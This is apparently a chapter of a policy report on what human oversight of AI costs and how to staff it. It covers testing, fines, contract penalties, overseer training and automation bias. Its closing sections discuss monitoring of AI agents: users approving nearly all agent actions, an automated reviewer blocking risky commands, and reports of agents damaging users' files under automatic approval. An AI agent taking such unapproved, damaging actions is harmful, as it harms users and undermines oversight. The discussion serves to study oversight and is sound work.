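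The answers have other limits. They are two years old, only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, and the person who answered was usually the head of IT. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated it for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated it for bias. A hospital can also test every model carefully and still give its doctors no time to question a score. The survey covers the testing but not that time, which is the part of the oversight budget that grows with the number of cases.

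The link between margins and testing does not prove that money causes testing, because richer hospitals differ from poorer ones in other ways that could explain it. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, and the system members were also more likely to evaluate it locally. A member hospital may rely on data scientists at head office whom an independent hospital could not hire, whatever its margin. Good management might produce both a healthy surplus and careful testing. Researchers can adjust for size and system membership, but not for differences they have not measured.

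A better study would compare hospitals' testing before and after their income changed for outside reasons, such as a new payment rate from the state. It is still reasonable to think that money plays some part, since testing takes staff time. The survey does not show how much testing an extra €30,000 would pay for.

### What fines add to the incentive

Deployers that break their duties under Article 26 will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The better-known limit of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices. All these figures are maximums, as Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, a guide on a trade site, points out. Fines for breaching Article 26 cannot start until its duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Each member state decides how far to fine its own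 public authorities, so a council or public hospital may face no fine.

For some deployers, the maximum fine is smaller than the yearly cost of compliance. A small lender with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. If it made 60,000 decisions a year, reviewing each one for 12 minutes would cost €480,000 a year. The chance of receiving the maximum fine in any year is surely low, so a lender that considered only the fine would not pay for full review.

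The lender has other reasons to pay for some review. It may owe compensation to people it wrongly refused, it can face separate fines under the GDPR, and an authority can restrict the system's use. But an inspector can check more easily whether a lender named and trained an overseer than whether that person had time to think. Fines therefore give deployers a stronger incentive to complete paperwork than to pay for hours of review, unless inspectors ask for caseloads and review times.

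### When the savings depend on cutting review

Promised savings can influence managers more than a fine, because managers write the savings into next year's budget. Suppose the benefits office spent 20 minutes on each decision before it bought the AI system, so that its 60,000 decisions took 13.3 full-time staff. Reviewing every output for 12 minutes takes 8 staff and saves 5.3, while reviewing each for 3 minutes takes 2 and saves 11.3.

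If the business case includes cutting 11 posts, someone has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that each review will take about three minutes. The overseers find out only after the posts have gone. To prevent this, a manager can ask for the expected review time before approving the savings, and keep the posts until the office has timed its overseers on real cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of savings that depended on less checking. Before the scheme, officers who found a mismatch between tax and welfare records would often contact employers to find out what a person had earned and when. The automated process left recipients to prove their earnings instead. When they did not, it commonly divided their annual income evenly across the year's fortnights.

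Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly income for anyone with irregular work. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and properly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. Officers could have caught the error by checking payslips, but the time spent on such checks was part of what the government expected to save. In 2019 it conceded that debts calculated only from averages were unlawful, and it later agreed to refund more than A$700 million.

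Robodebt is imperfect evidence about AI because its income averaging was simple arithmetic, and more reviewers alone could not have made an unlawful calculation lawful. But the case shows that missing reviews can lead, years later, to refunds and legal claims paid from somebody else's budget.

### Penalties in contracts

A deployer can also try to create the incentive itself by making its supplier pay when human checks fail. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) presents a formal model of how large such a payment can be. The model covers penalty clauses between businesses, not fines from a regulator. In it, a supplier of AI-assisted expert work, such as credit assessments, claims to have skilled people overseeing the software, but the client can't tell from the finished work whether those people exist or could catch a mistake.

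The supplier can make its claim believable by promising to pay a sum L if the work fails. In Bauer's model the promise has to meet three conditions, where v is the value of the job:

- L is at least v ÷ θ, where θ is the chance that the client can establish the failure. A client who can prove only some failures needs a larger payment for each one.
- L is no more than the money the supplier could actually pay, including insurance.
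- L is no more than m × v, where m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

If the job is worth €100,000 and the client can establish 60% of failures, the promise must be at least €167,000. Courts must then enforce promises of at least 1.67 times the loss. If they enforce promises only up to the loss, a large enough promise is unenforceable. The chance θ of establishing a failure also falls when the client checks the work with software built on the same AI model as the supplier's, because the two may make the same mistakes.

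Since 2015, English courts have been able to enforce a contract clause that sets a payment for breach above the actual loss, if the clause protects a legitimate interest and the payment is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer asks what happens if keeping capable people in reserve counts as such an interest. Clients pay for that capability only if suppliers can prove it by contract, which requires courts to enforce promises to pay large sums. The argument is circular, so the model can settle in either of two states. Either courts enforce high multiples of the loss and suppliers can prove their human checks, or courts enforce only compensation and suppliers can't prove them this way. For England, the calibrated boundary between the two states is 1.77 times the loss. In the model, the United States and Austria end up in the compensation state whatever people expect.

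If insurers withdraw AI cover for long enough, suppliers can no longer afford to make large promises, the courts see no capability to protect, and the market falls into the compensation state. Restoring the cover later does not reverse this. Some insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so the scenario is not purely theoretical.

A computer has checked the central proofs, so the model's weak point is its assumptions. Bauer calibrated the numbers from legal sources and earlier models instead of estimating them from court decisions, and knows of no court that has recognised human capability as a legitimate interest. A deployer therefore cannot use the model to predict what a judge would award. Bauer also runs a compliance advisory firm.

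A contract clause that charges several times the loss after a failure may end up recovering only the loss. This is a practical reason to prefer ordinary obligations to penalties when drafting. Bauer argues that parties can avoid much of the problem by turning the penalty into an ordinary obligation. For example, a bank could agree to pay its supplier a higher fee for each month in which the supplier proves that named people reviewed an agreed number of cases. The bank can check this while the work is going on, and doesn't need a court to approve a penalty.

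### Ways to pay

A deployer that cannot afford full review has four main options, and it can combine them:

| Option | Cost it reduces | Suits | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Review time | Large caseloads with reversible outputs | The office raises the flagging threshold whenever staff are short |
| Pooling | Fixed costs | Small deployers with the same system | Nobody at the site can interpret the shared test results |
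| Contract terms | Testing, logs, unexpected review | Buyers with bargaining power | The deployer has never used its right to see test data |
| Not deploying | All of them | Few cases, or serious harm that overseers cannot reverse | Staff use an unapproved tool for the same task |

Reviewing only a sample of decisions works if a later correction can still help the person. A benefits office can repay someone whose claim it wrongly reduced, but it can't undo an eviction that followed. Where later correction can still help, the deployer can focus review time on the decisions where mistakes do most damage, for instance by reviewing every refusal and partial award, and a sample of full awards. Partial awards need full review because a sample would miss some people who were awarded too little.

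Pooling spreads the fixed costs. Ten councils with 1,000 decisions each can share training materials, a legal review and a data scientist, but each has to test the system on its own cases. If two-thirds of the €30,000 is shareable, each council pays €12 a decision instead of €30. If they could share all of it, each would pay €3. Ten small hospitals that combine their scans can also collect enough rare cases for a useful test. They should still check each site's results separately, because a good average can hide one hospital where an old scanner makes the tool unreliable.

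In the US figures, hospitals in larger systems test more, which fits the idea that sharing helps but does not prove it. Hospitals that pool resources need a legal basis for sharing patient data, and each deployer remains responsible for its own overseers. If a shared expert is two hours away, someone on site needs the authority to stop a tool at night.

Contract terms can move some costs to the provider. Mills reports that contracts increasingly include warranties that an AI system complies with the law. A warranty may bring in money after a failure, but it does not give an overseer more time, and the deployer keeps its own duties under Article 26. Terms that reduce the work are more useful. For example, the provider could agree to pay for a new local test after each major update, or to supply overseers with searchable logs.

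A limit on the number of flags is also worth asking for. If the benefits office budgets for the system to flag 15% of decisions and an update raises this to 25%, review time grows from 1,800 to 3,000 hours, which costs another €48,000 a year. The contract could make the provider give notice of such a change and pay part of the extra cost. It should not reward the provider simply for sending fewer flags, because the easiest way to send fewer is to stop flagging doubtful cases. A small council may have too little bargaining power to get any of these terms alone, which is another reason to buy jointly.

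If none of this makes oversight affordable, the remaining options are to use the system for fewer tasks or not to deploy it. On the same figures, the system with full review saves 8 minutes a decision, worth about €5.33. An organisation therefore needs about 5,600 decisions a year to recover €30,000 in fixed costs, before paying for the licence. The large office handles far more than that. The council with 1,000 decisions would save about €5,300 in staff time but spend €30,000, so it would lose money even if the software were free. It would still lose money if it pooled oversight at €12 a decision.

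The CT tool may also bring a patient with a haemorrhage to a radiologist's attention sooner, and a hospital could reasonably pay for that even if the tool saved no staff time. People who wait longer for a decision because an organisation refused an AI system are worse off too. The comparison should weigh these benefits against the full price of oversight, and an organisation cannot afford a system that is worth having only if nobody has time to check it.

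## Finding, training and empowering the people who oversee

Money for review hours only helps if an organisation has people with the knowledge and authority to use those hours well. Some organisations struggle to hire people with that knowledge, while others employ them but give them too little time or power.

### What the job requires

Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they have both understanding, which means recognising that something needs doing, and control, which means having the means to do it. A radiologist may see that the CT tool has missed a haemorrhage but be unable to change its report, while a night manager may be able to switch the tool off but be unable to read a scan. Recruitment and training mostly supply understanding. Control depends on the software and the organisation's rules, so more training would not enable the radiologist to change the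 report.

Besides expertise, the EDPS wants overseers to have "fitting intentions", which means trying to keep the system's decisions fair and to prevent undue harm. It points out that deadlines, cost limits and profit targets also shape what people try to do. In one experiment it cites, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Even conscientious overseers will probably put speed first if their employer rewards them for closing files quickly.

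The time an overseer needs depends on the judgement involved. In an example from the EDPS, an overseer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Time pressure can also strengthen automation bias, because people in a hurry are less likely to look for information that contradicts the computer.

A deployer can write these requirements into a job description in terms that are much easier to check than "responsible for AI oversight". For the CT tool, the overseer might have to be a qualified radiologist who has studied 20 of the tool's known mistakes, has four hours a week for audits, and may suspend the tool without asking anyone.

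### Specialists who can evaluate systems

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax service, expanded its use of AI while losing many of the people who could evaluate it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, compared with the 10 that the IRS had reported in August 2022.

That comparison exaggerates the growth. The 10 uses come from a public list, while the 126 come from a fuller internal one. In addition, 43 uses that began before August 2022 were not added to the internal list until 2023 or later. The IRS started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025, so its use of AI probably tripled rather than grew twelvefold. Most of the 126 were still in development.

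Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and statistics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. Most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors. A separate AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff, and the IRS paused that team's support for 10 of its 11 AI uses. Across the agency, about 40% of IT staff and 80% of executives left in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

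The IRS ran short of AI specialists because the government was cutting its workforce, not because the labour market had none. The agency dismissed some AI experts because they were recent hires still on probation. It later rehired some of them, but moved many to other work. A hiring freeze then stopped it from using a fast-track procedure that had helped it recruit data scientists. Cuts that start with the newest employees are likely to seriously weaken AI oversight in an organisation that has only recently taken up AI, because many of its specialists will be recent hires.

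GAO found that the IRS had neither identified the AI skills it needed nor planned how to get them. A workforce planning official said the agency first had to finish its strategic plans. Existing hiring plans focused on customer support and auditing, so officials expected to rely on training their remaining staff. GAO thinks training could close some of the gaps but not all. The IRS agreed to identify the missing skills and write a workforce plan.

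A shortage of ordinary staff can also limit how useful an AI system is. Most of the IRS's compliance and fraud tools give a risk score or recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing tax returns to audit, because it might have nobody to carry out the audits.

The audit covers one agency in an unusual year, so it is weak evidence of how scarce specialists are elsewhere. GAO also did not test whether the remaining staff missed more errors. But an organisation that doesn't know which skills it needs cannot tell how many departures would leave it short of those skills.

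### Ordinary staff who use AI

Many people who check AI outputs are caseworkers, nurses or recruiters whose software now has an AI feature, rather than AI specialists. The Auditor General of Ontario found that only 3% of the province's public servants had taken its voluntary course on AI.

That figure measures attendance, not how many staff could recognise a bad output. Some of the other 97% may have learned about AI elsewhere or may never use it at work. Still, a voluntary course is a poor way to reach the people who most need it, because someone who trusts a tool completely has little reason to sign up for a lesson on its mistakes. The amended Article 4 will not help much, because it does not require any particular level of AI literacy.

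A deployer with little money could make training compulsory only for staff whose AI tools affect decisions about people. An hour on the mistakes made by the tool they use every day would probably help them more than a day on the history of AI.

### Governance staff

Governance staff write the policies, keep the inventory and check whether the organisation follows its own rules. Much of the evidence on how many governance staff organisations need comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that also sells training and certificates.

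Almost every organisation in the IAPP's survey seemed to want more AI governance staff. In *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), only 10 of 671 respondents (1.5%) said they would need no more in the next 12 months. However, only 23.5% said that finding qualified people was part of the difficulty, so the main obstacle may be money for salaries rather than a lack of candidates.

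Other answers fit that explanation. Treasury & Risk (2025) reports that 64% of participants in an IAPP survey called their AI governance budget somewhat or much less than sufficient. In IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), 20% of nearly 600 professionals put a lack of budget for governance staff, practices and tools among their top three risks. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) also names recruitment among what suffers when budgets are too small.

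The staffing figures call for some caution. They date from spring 2024, before most of the AI Act's duties applied. The IAPP also recruits respondents mainly from its own members, according to *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), which describes the following year's survey. People who work in governance have an interest in saying that their employers need more of it. But an organisation with no governance staff has hardly anyone to answer the survey, so the figures could miss the worst shortages.

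AI governance also often goes to teams that are already short of people. Sentinella and colleagues found that privacy teams had the main responsibility for it in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams in another 22%. ISACA (2026), the IT audit, security and governance association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median size of their teams had fallen from eight people to five. Technical privacy roles were understaffed at 47% of organisations, compared with 37% for legal and compliance roles. Those percentages describe privacy work, but a shortage of technical staff will matter more if a team of five also takes on AI.

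Hiring people to oversee AI is harder when nobody agrees on what the job is. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* sorts the work into eight types, from policy and law to engineering and assurance, using surveys and job advertisements that the IAPP collected between January and July 2026. Casovan warns that teams duplicate work or pursue different aims when their responsibilities overlap. One person who can do all eight types of work could take a long time to find, so an employer would do better to list the tasks its own AI systems create and see which of them current staff can already do.

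None of these surveys counts the people who oversee AI. A hospital can fill every post in its governance team and still have no radiologist with time to audit its AI tool for CT scans.

### Whether training works

To find out whether training improves oversight, researchers could train half of a group and compare how many planted errors each half catches. In the recent trials with doctors, however, everyone had already had training.

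*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw correct recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had seen.

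| Average score | Correct advice | Wrong advice in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, so if the wrong advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

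So 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear how much the wrong advice misled doctors. Doctors who saw wrong advice did worse than those who saw correct advice, but correct advice helps considerably. Without any AI, the doctors who saw wrong advice might also have scored about 73%, in which case the errors deprived them of help without misleading them. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, which probably explains part of it.

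How doctors should be trained depends on which explanation is right. If the advice misled them, they need to learn when to doubt it, but if they only lacked help with a difficult case, they need better diagnostic skills or a colleague to ask.

The 60 physicians in another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had also all had AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then practised with a chatbot. The paper notes that research on automation bias at this stage of medical training is still limited.

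Training that exposes overseers to a system's failures has better support. The EDPS cites research on process control (supervising industrial equipment) in which people who experienced the system's failures during training showed less automation bias. This makes sense because overseers of a good system rarely encounter its mistakes at work. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases and an overseer checks 20 cases a day, they will encounter a mistake on average every ten working days, whereas a training session can present ten in an afternoon.

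The EDPS also recommends telling overseers which kind of mistake matters more. A bank may want them to look out for legitimate payments flagged as fraud, while a breast-screening service may care most about missed cancers. Where the task has no clear right answer, such as judging whether a comment is abusive, overseers need criteria for a good decision.

A deployer can also produce some of the missing evidence itself. If it has 40 overseers to train and can take only 20 at a time, it can choose the first 20 at random and, once they have been trained, give both groups the same test cases before the second group starts the course. With so few people, only a large difference between the groups would be convincing, but even a rough result would be better evidence of whether the training works than a record of who attended.

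### Changing the screen instead

Showing people how accurate an AI is can help even those who have already had training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

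The two trials used different models and made different comparisons, so their results do not show that the lights recovered half of the 14 points lost in Pakistan. The benefit could also be small, because the interval is wide. The physicians received both kinds of information together, so it is impossible to tell which one helped.

Another weakness is that the traffic light relied on the average rating of three language models from different developers. These models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted, because they would not have made it themselves. They may be much worse at spotting a mistake that they all tend to make, and the light would then turn green for a wrong answer. A hospital that wants to use such a signal should test it on mistakes its tool has made in real work.

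Overseers' judgement can also depend on when they see the AI's suggestion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The obvious remedy is to record the overseer's opinion before showing them the AI's. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that are not urgent, partly because comparing the two opinions can reveal automation bias.

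This remedy takes extra time, since the overseer has to work out every case without help. It would also defeat the purpose of a CT tool that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. The hospital could let the tool reorder the queue but hide the marked regions until the radiologist has entered a first impression.

### When people lose the skill they need

An overseer who relies on AI every day may gradually get worse at the task. Researchers have documented this pattern among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies, according to Medical Economics.

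The 2025 colonoscopy study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards.

If the doctors did lose skill, the loss was large and quick. But the study compared two periods without a control group of centres that had not adopted AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear. The result is a good reason to monitor skills, but it is weak evidence about how fast they decline in other jobs.

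Lost skill matters for oversight because people notice a machine's mistake by knowing what the right answer looks like. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas will also be worse at noticing one that the AI has missed. Lost skill matters even more when the system stops working. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators found that the pilots had not been adequately trained to handle such a situation without automation.

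Aviation is an extreme case, since a benefits officer whose software fails can usually wait until tomorrow, but the practical answer is similar. An organisation can schedule regular work without the AI system and compare the results with earlier ones. A clinic might switch the tool off for one session a month, provided patients still receive the normal standard of care. If switching it off would put patients at risk, staff can practise on old cases instead.

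New staff are a harder problem because a trainee who has always worked with an AI tool may never acquire the skills that experienced radiologists can lose. A hospital that expects today's trainees to oversee its AI in ten years has to give them enough practice without it now.

### What training cannot fix

Managers often choose training as the remedy because it is easy to buy and easy to record. It suits some problems much better than others:

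| Problem | What training can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers misread a score | Explain it with cases from their own work | Clearer wording on the screen |
| They do not know how the tool fails | Show real failures and practise the response | A supply of past mistakes from the provider and the logs |
| They know about automation bias but still defer | Probably a little | Their own judgement first, or a tested warning for doubtful cases |
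| They have 3 minutes for a 12-minute review | Make them slightly faster | More staff or fewer cases |
| They fear criticism for rejecting an output | Almost nothing | Written authority and managers who respect it |
| Their own skill is fading | Provide practice | Regular time to work without the system |

Before paying for a training course, a manager can ask overseers why they let through the last output they doubted. A course may help if they say they did not know what the score meant, but it won't if they say 40 other cases were waiting.

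### Authority to overrule

Overseers need permission in advance to reject an output or stop the system. If the on-call radiologist has to call a manager before suspending the CT tool, the tool keeps running until someone answers. Reporting the decision afterwards keeps the manager informed without causing a delay.

Some managers will reasonably worry that overseers could misuse this freedom. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. For example, a caseworker might overrule a sound recommendation because they are prejudiced against the applicant. But if managers examine only the rejections, they teach staff that accepting an output is safe and rejecting it is risky. It is fairer to check a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs after the decision, and ask the same questions about each.

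Small differences in effort have a similar effect. Many systems let a user accept an output with one click but demand a written explanation for a rejection. These explanations help the organisation find faults in the system, but having to write one also gives a tired person a reason to click "accept". The software could also ask for a short reason for a random share of acceptances, or offer a list of common reasons for rejection.

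The organisation also has to decide how it will treat an overseer who misses something. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats, and recommends asking why the system sent them so many alerts or why the procedures didn't help them. People will be reluctant to take a job where they are blamed for failures they cannot prevent. Managers can still hold an overseer responsible for approving files without opening them, but they should first find out how many files that person had to approve.

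Targets can stop staff from using the oversight authority that a policy gives them. If a benefits office sets a target of 20 cases an hour, an officer who spends 15 minutes checking a doubtful output falls four cases behind. The office can exclude such cases from the target, or measure how many of the officer's decisions are upheld on appeal. Appeals arrive late and many people never appeal, so that measure works only alongside others.

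### A separate job or an added duty

A dedicated overseer has time set aside for the work and sees enough of the system's outputs to recognise patterns. An overseer who does not have to meet the department's production targets also finds it easier to recommend switching a tool off. But a dedicated post is expensive, and a person who only checks other people's work may lose touch with the field.

If oversight is part of an existing job, the person doing it knows the case and is there when the output appears. For a small council this may be the only affordable choice. The risk is that the employer adds the duty without setting aside any hours for it. A nurse who takes on an AI audit and keeps every other task will do the audit last, or at home.

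The staff and time an organisation needs depend on the kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how a system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight of whether it meets legal and contractual duties. A radiologist can correct one patient's report as part of ordinary work. But someone has to collect and compare hundreds of cases to find out that an AI tool has been missing more haemorrhages on one scanner since March, and few clinicians can do that between patients.

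Large deployers should therefore probably have staff oversee the AI in real time as part of their existing jobs, and have a dedicated person or team look for patterns. A small deployer can share that person or team with similar organisations. Whenever it adds oversight to someone's job, it should state how many hours a week this will take and which task the person will stop doing.

When three-quarters of a dedicated governance team leaves, as happened at the IRS, the organisation can lose most of the team's knowledge. Having a second person in each department who knows the work gives some protection.

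### Field experts or technical staff

A radiologist can see that a scan shows a haemorrhage, and a data scientist can work out whether a rise in flagged scans comes from sicker patients or a software fault, but few people in either job can do both. The field expert should have the final say on individual decisions, because these depend on the particular patient, applicant or claim.

But expertise does not guarantee good oversight. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One suggested cause is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

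This can be true even though doctors in the Pakistan trial apparently trusted the machine too much. A doctor may reject sound advice that conflicts with a firm opinion and accept poor advice when unsure, in both cases responding to their own confidence rather than to the quality of the advice. So an overseer who rejects many outputs is not necessarily a good one, and training should include cases in which the system is right and the expert's first impression is wrong.

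These results also do not justify removing the clinician. An average over many studies is a poor guide to how well a system will work with one hospital's old scanner or unusual patients, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems even if they are accurate.

A mixed group works better than a single profession for decisions about whole systems. In February 2026 the IRS reintroduced reviews of its high-impact AI by a group that includes tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers. The group independently checks whether the people responsible for a system have completed the required risk management. It is too early to know how well this works, especially after the staff losses of 2025.

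Such groups fail easily if their members cannot understand one another. Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, told Legaltech News that many problems in AI governance come from "a mismatch of expectations across functions". A regular meeting about real cases may help more than a shared glossary. For example, a radiologist could bring five outputs that look wrong, and a data scientist could explain what they have in common.

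An organisation that can afford only one kind of expert should usually choose someone who knows the field where the AI is used, and buy the technical evaluation from outside. A consultant can test the system twice a year, but someone on site has to question its outputs every day.

### Signs that overseers cannot do the job

A manager can find many of these problems by spending an hour with one overseer. The training record may show that everyone passed when the only test was a quiz at the end of a slide presentation. A better test is to ask the overseer to show how to stop the system and describe its last two mistakes. Someone who cannot do this has probably had the wrong training, even if they passed the quiz.

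The rota and the list of targets can also show whether staff are able to oversee the system in practice. Oversight may be in someone's job description without any time set aside for it. There may be no deputy to audit the system when the overseer is on holiday. If the monthly report ranks staff by the number of cases they close, those who check most carefully may come last because checking takes time.

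Requiring a manager's approval for overrides is a warning sign even if the manager always agrees, because staff stop asking when each request takes half an hour. The manager should ask the overseer when someone last rejected an output against a superior's wishes, and what happened to that person afterwards. If the overseer can't remember a case, the system may be excellent, or staff may be afraid to reject its outputs.

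## Keeping oversight current when the AI system changes

Overseers learn how one version of an AI system behaves on the cases their organisation had at the time. When the software, the cases or the way the system is used changes, some of what they learned is no longer true, even if the screen looks the same.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | What the overseer no longer knows | Event that should trigger a new check |
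|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Which mistakes are typical, and what a given score means | A release notice, a new version number in the log, or a jump in the share of flagged cases |
| The cases change | How well the system handles the new ones | New equipment, a new law or form, or an unusual rise in volume |
| Staff find new uses | Whether anyone has tested the system for the task | A request from another department, or a trial that passes its end date |
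| The system gains the power to act | What it can do before anyone looks | Any new permission, connected system or default setting |

Suppose a radiologist has learned that the CT tool tends to miss small bleeds near the skull, and always checks there. An update might fix that weakness but introduce another elsewhere, so the radiologist would be checking most carefully in the wrong place. The provider may not announce such a change clearly.

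The cases an AI system handles can change because people outside the organisation use AI too. The UK National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns public bodies to expect more applications, more repeat or poor-quality applications, and fraud that is harder to detect. For example, a benefits office that tested its tool on forms people wrote themselves may soon be using it on forms written by chatbots.

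Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that shows how much the setting matters. Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small office vending machine, and Claude lost money. Months later, with improved models and better oversight tools, the AI did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a PlayStation.

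New uses often start as trials. According to the National Audit Office, one of the main pitfalls of piloting AI is that trials drift into live use without proper controls. A tool that a clerk tried on the minutes of internal meetings may end up summarising medical evidence for appeals, although nobody approved that use. Setting an end date for the trial helps if the tool stops working on that date unless someone renews the trial.

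A change to a single default setting can let an AI system act without a user's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask users to approve its actions unless they chose otherwise. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans, including one for teams, would run in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, other software reviews each action and blocks those it judges too risky. Administrators could fix a different setting for everyone. If they had not, a team's procedures saying that staff approve every action could have become outdated overnight.

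### The time that re-testing takes

If a provider issues six updates a year and re-testing takes 40 hours each time, the deployer needs 240 hours a year. That is 0.16 of a full-time post at 1,500 productive hours a year, and costs €9,600 at €40 an hour. Most organisations could manage this for one system, but a council with ten such systems would need 1.6 full-time posts.

Time may limit testing more than money does. An overseer with four hours a week for audits needs ten weeks to do 40 hours of testing, but a system updated six times a year changes about every nine weeks. The overseer would still be testing one update when the next arrived, and would have no time for other audits.

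The deployer can save time by keeping 200 past cases with known answers, including some the system once got wrong, and running them as a first test after every update. If that takes four hours, and only two of the six updates change the results enough to need the full 40-hour test, the total falls to 104 hours. However, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 cases will probably not appear among the 200. Whichever test the deployer uses, someone also has to tell the overseers which mistakes are new.

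AI companies can release models much faster than this. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. Re-testing after each release would have taken 160 hours, about four-fifths of one employee's productive time over those weeks. The European standard on human oversight was still a draft that autumn, more than three years after the Commission requested it in May 2023.

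That comparison exaggerates the problem for most deployers, because a standard describes ways of working that should outlast any single model, and nobody has to adopt every release. The supplier of a CT tool may keep the same model for years. A more practical problem is the timing of the deployer's own reviews. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 is one-off or periodic, while an agent's behaviour may change between assessments. Deployers must update the assessment when circumstances change, which they can only do if they notice the change.

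### Why approving every action stops working

An AI agent carries out a series of actions by itself, such as sending messages or changing records. If it takes 600 actions a day and an overseer spends 30 seconds approving each one, the overseer needs five hours a day. Many users respond by approving actions without reading them or by turning off the approval requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use up to early 2026, before the default changed. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the work, intervening when needed.

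That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting make it less reassuring. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons concern harm. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

Newer figures from Anthropic suggest that users pay little attention to approval requests, since they accept 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode software blocked 89% of the same commands.

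In this experiment, the human check added almost nothing to the software. Testers stopped only six commands that the software let through, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the software alone. The result comes from the company that sells the software, and the testers were working on code that was not their own. People may be more careful with their own files, though not always careful enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

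Almost half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February data were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A council cannot take back a letter that a claimant has already read, so programmers' habits are a poor guide to how closely a benefits office should check an agent's work.

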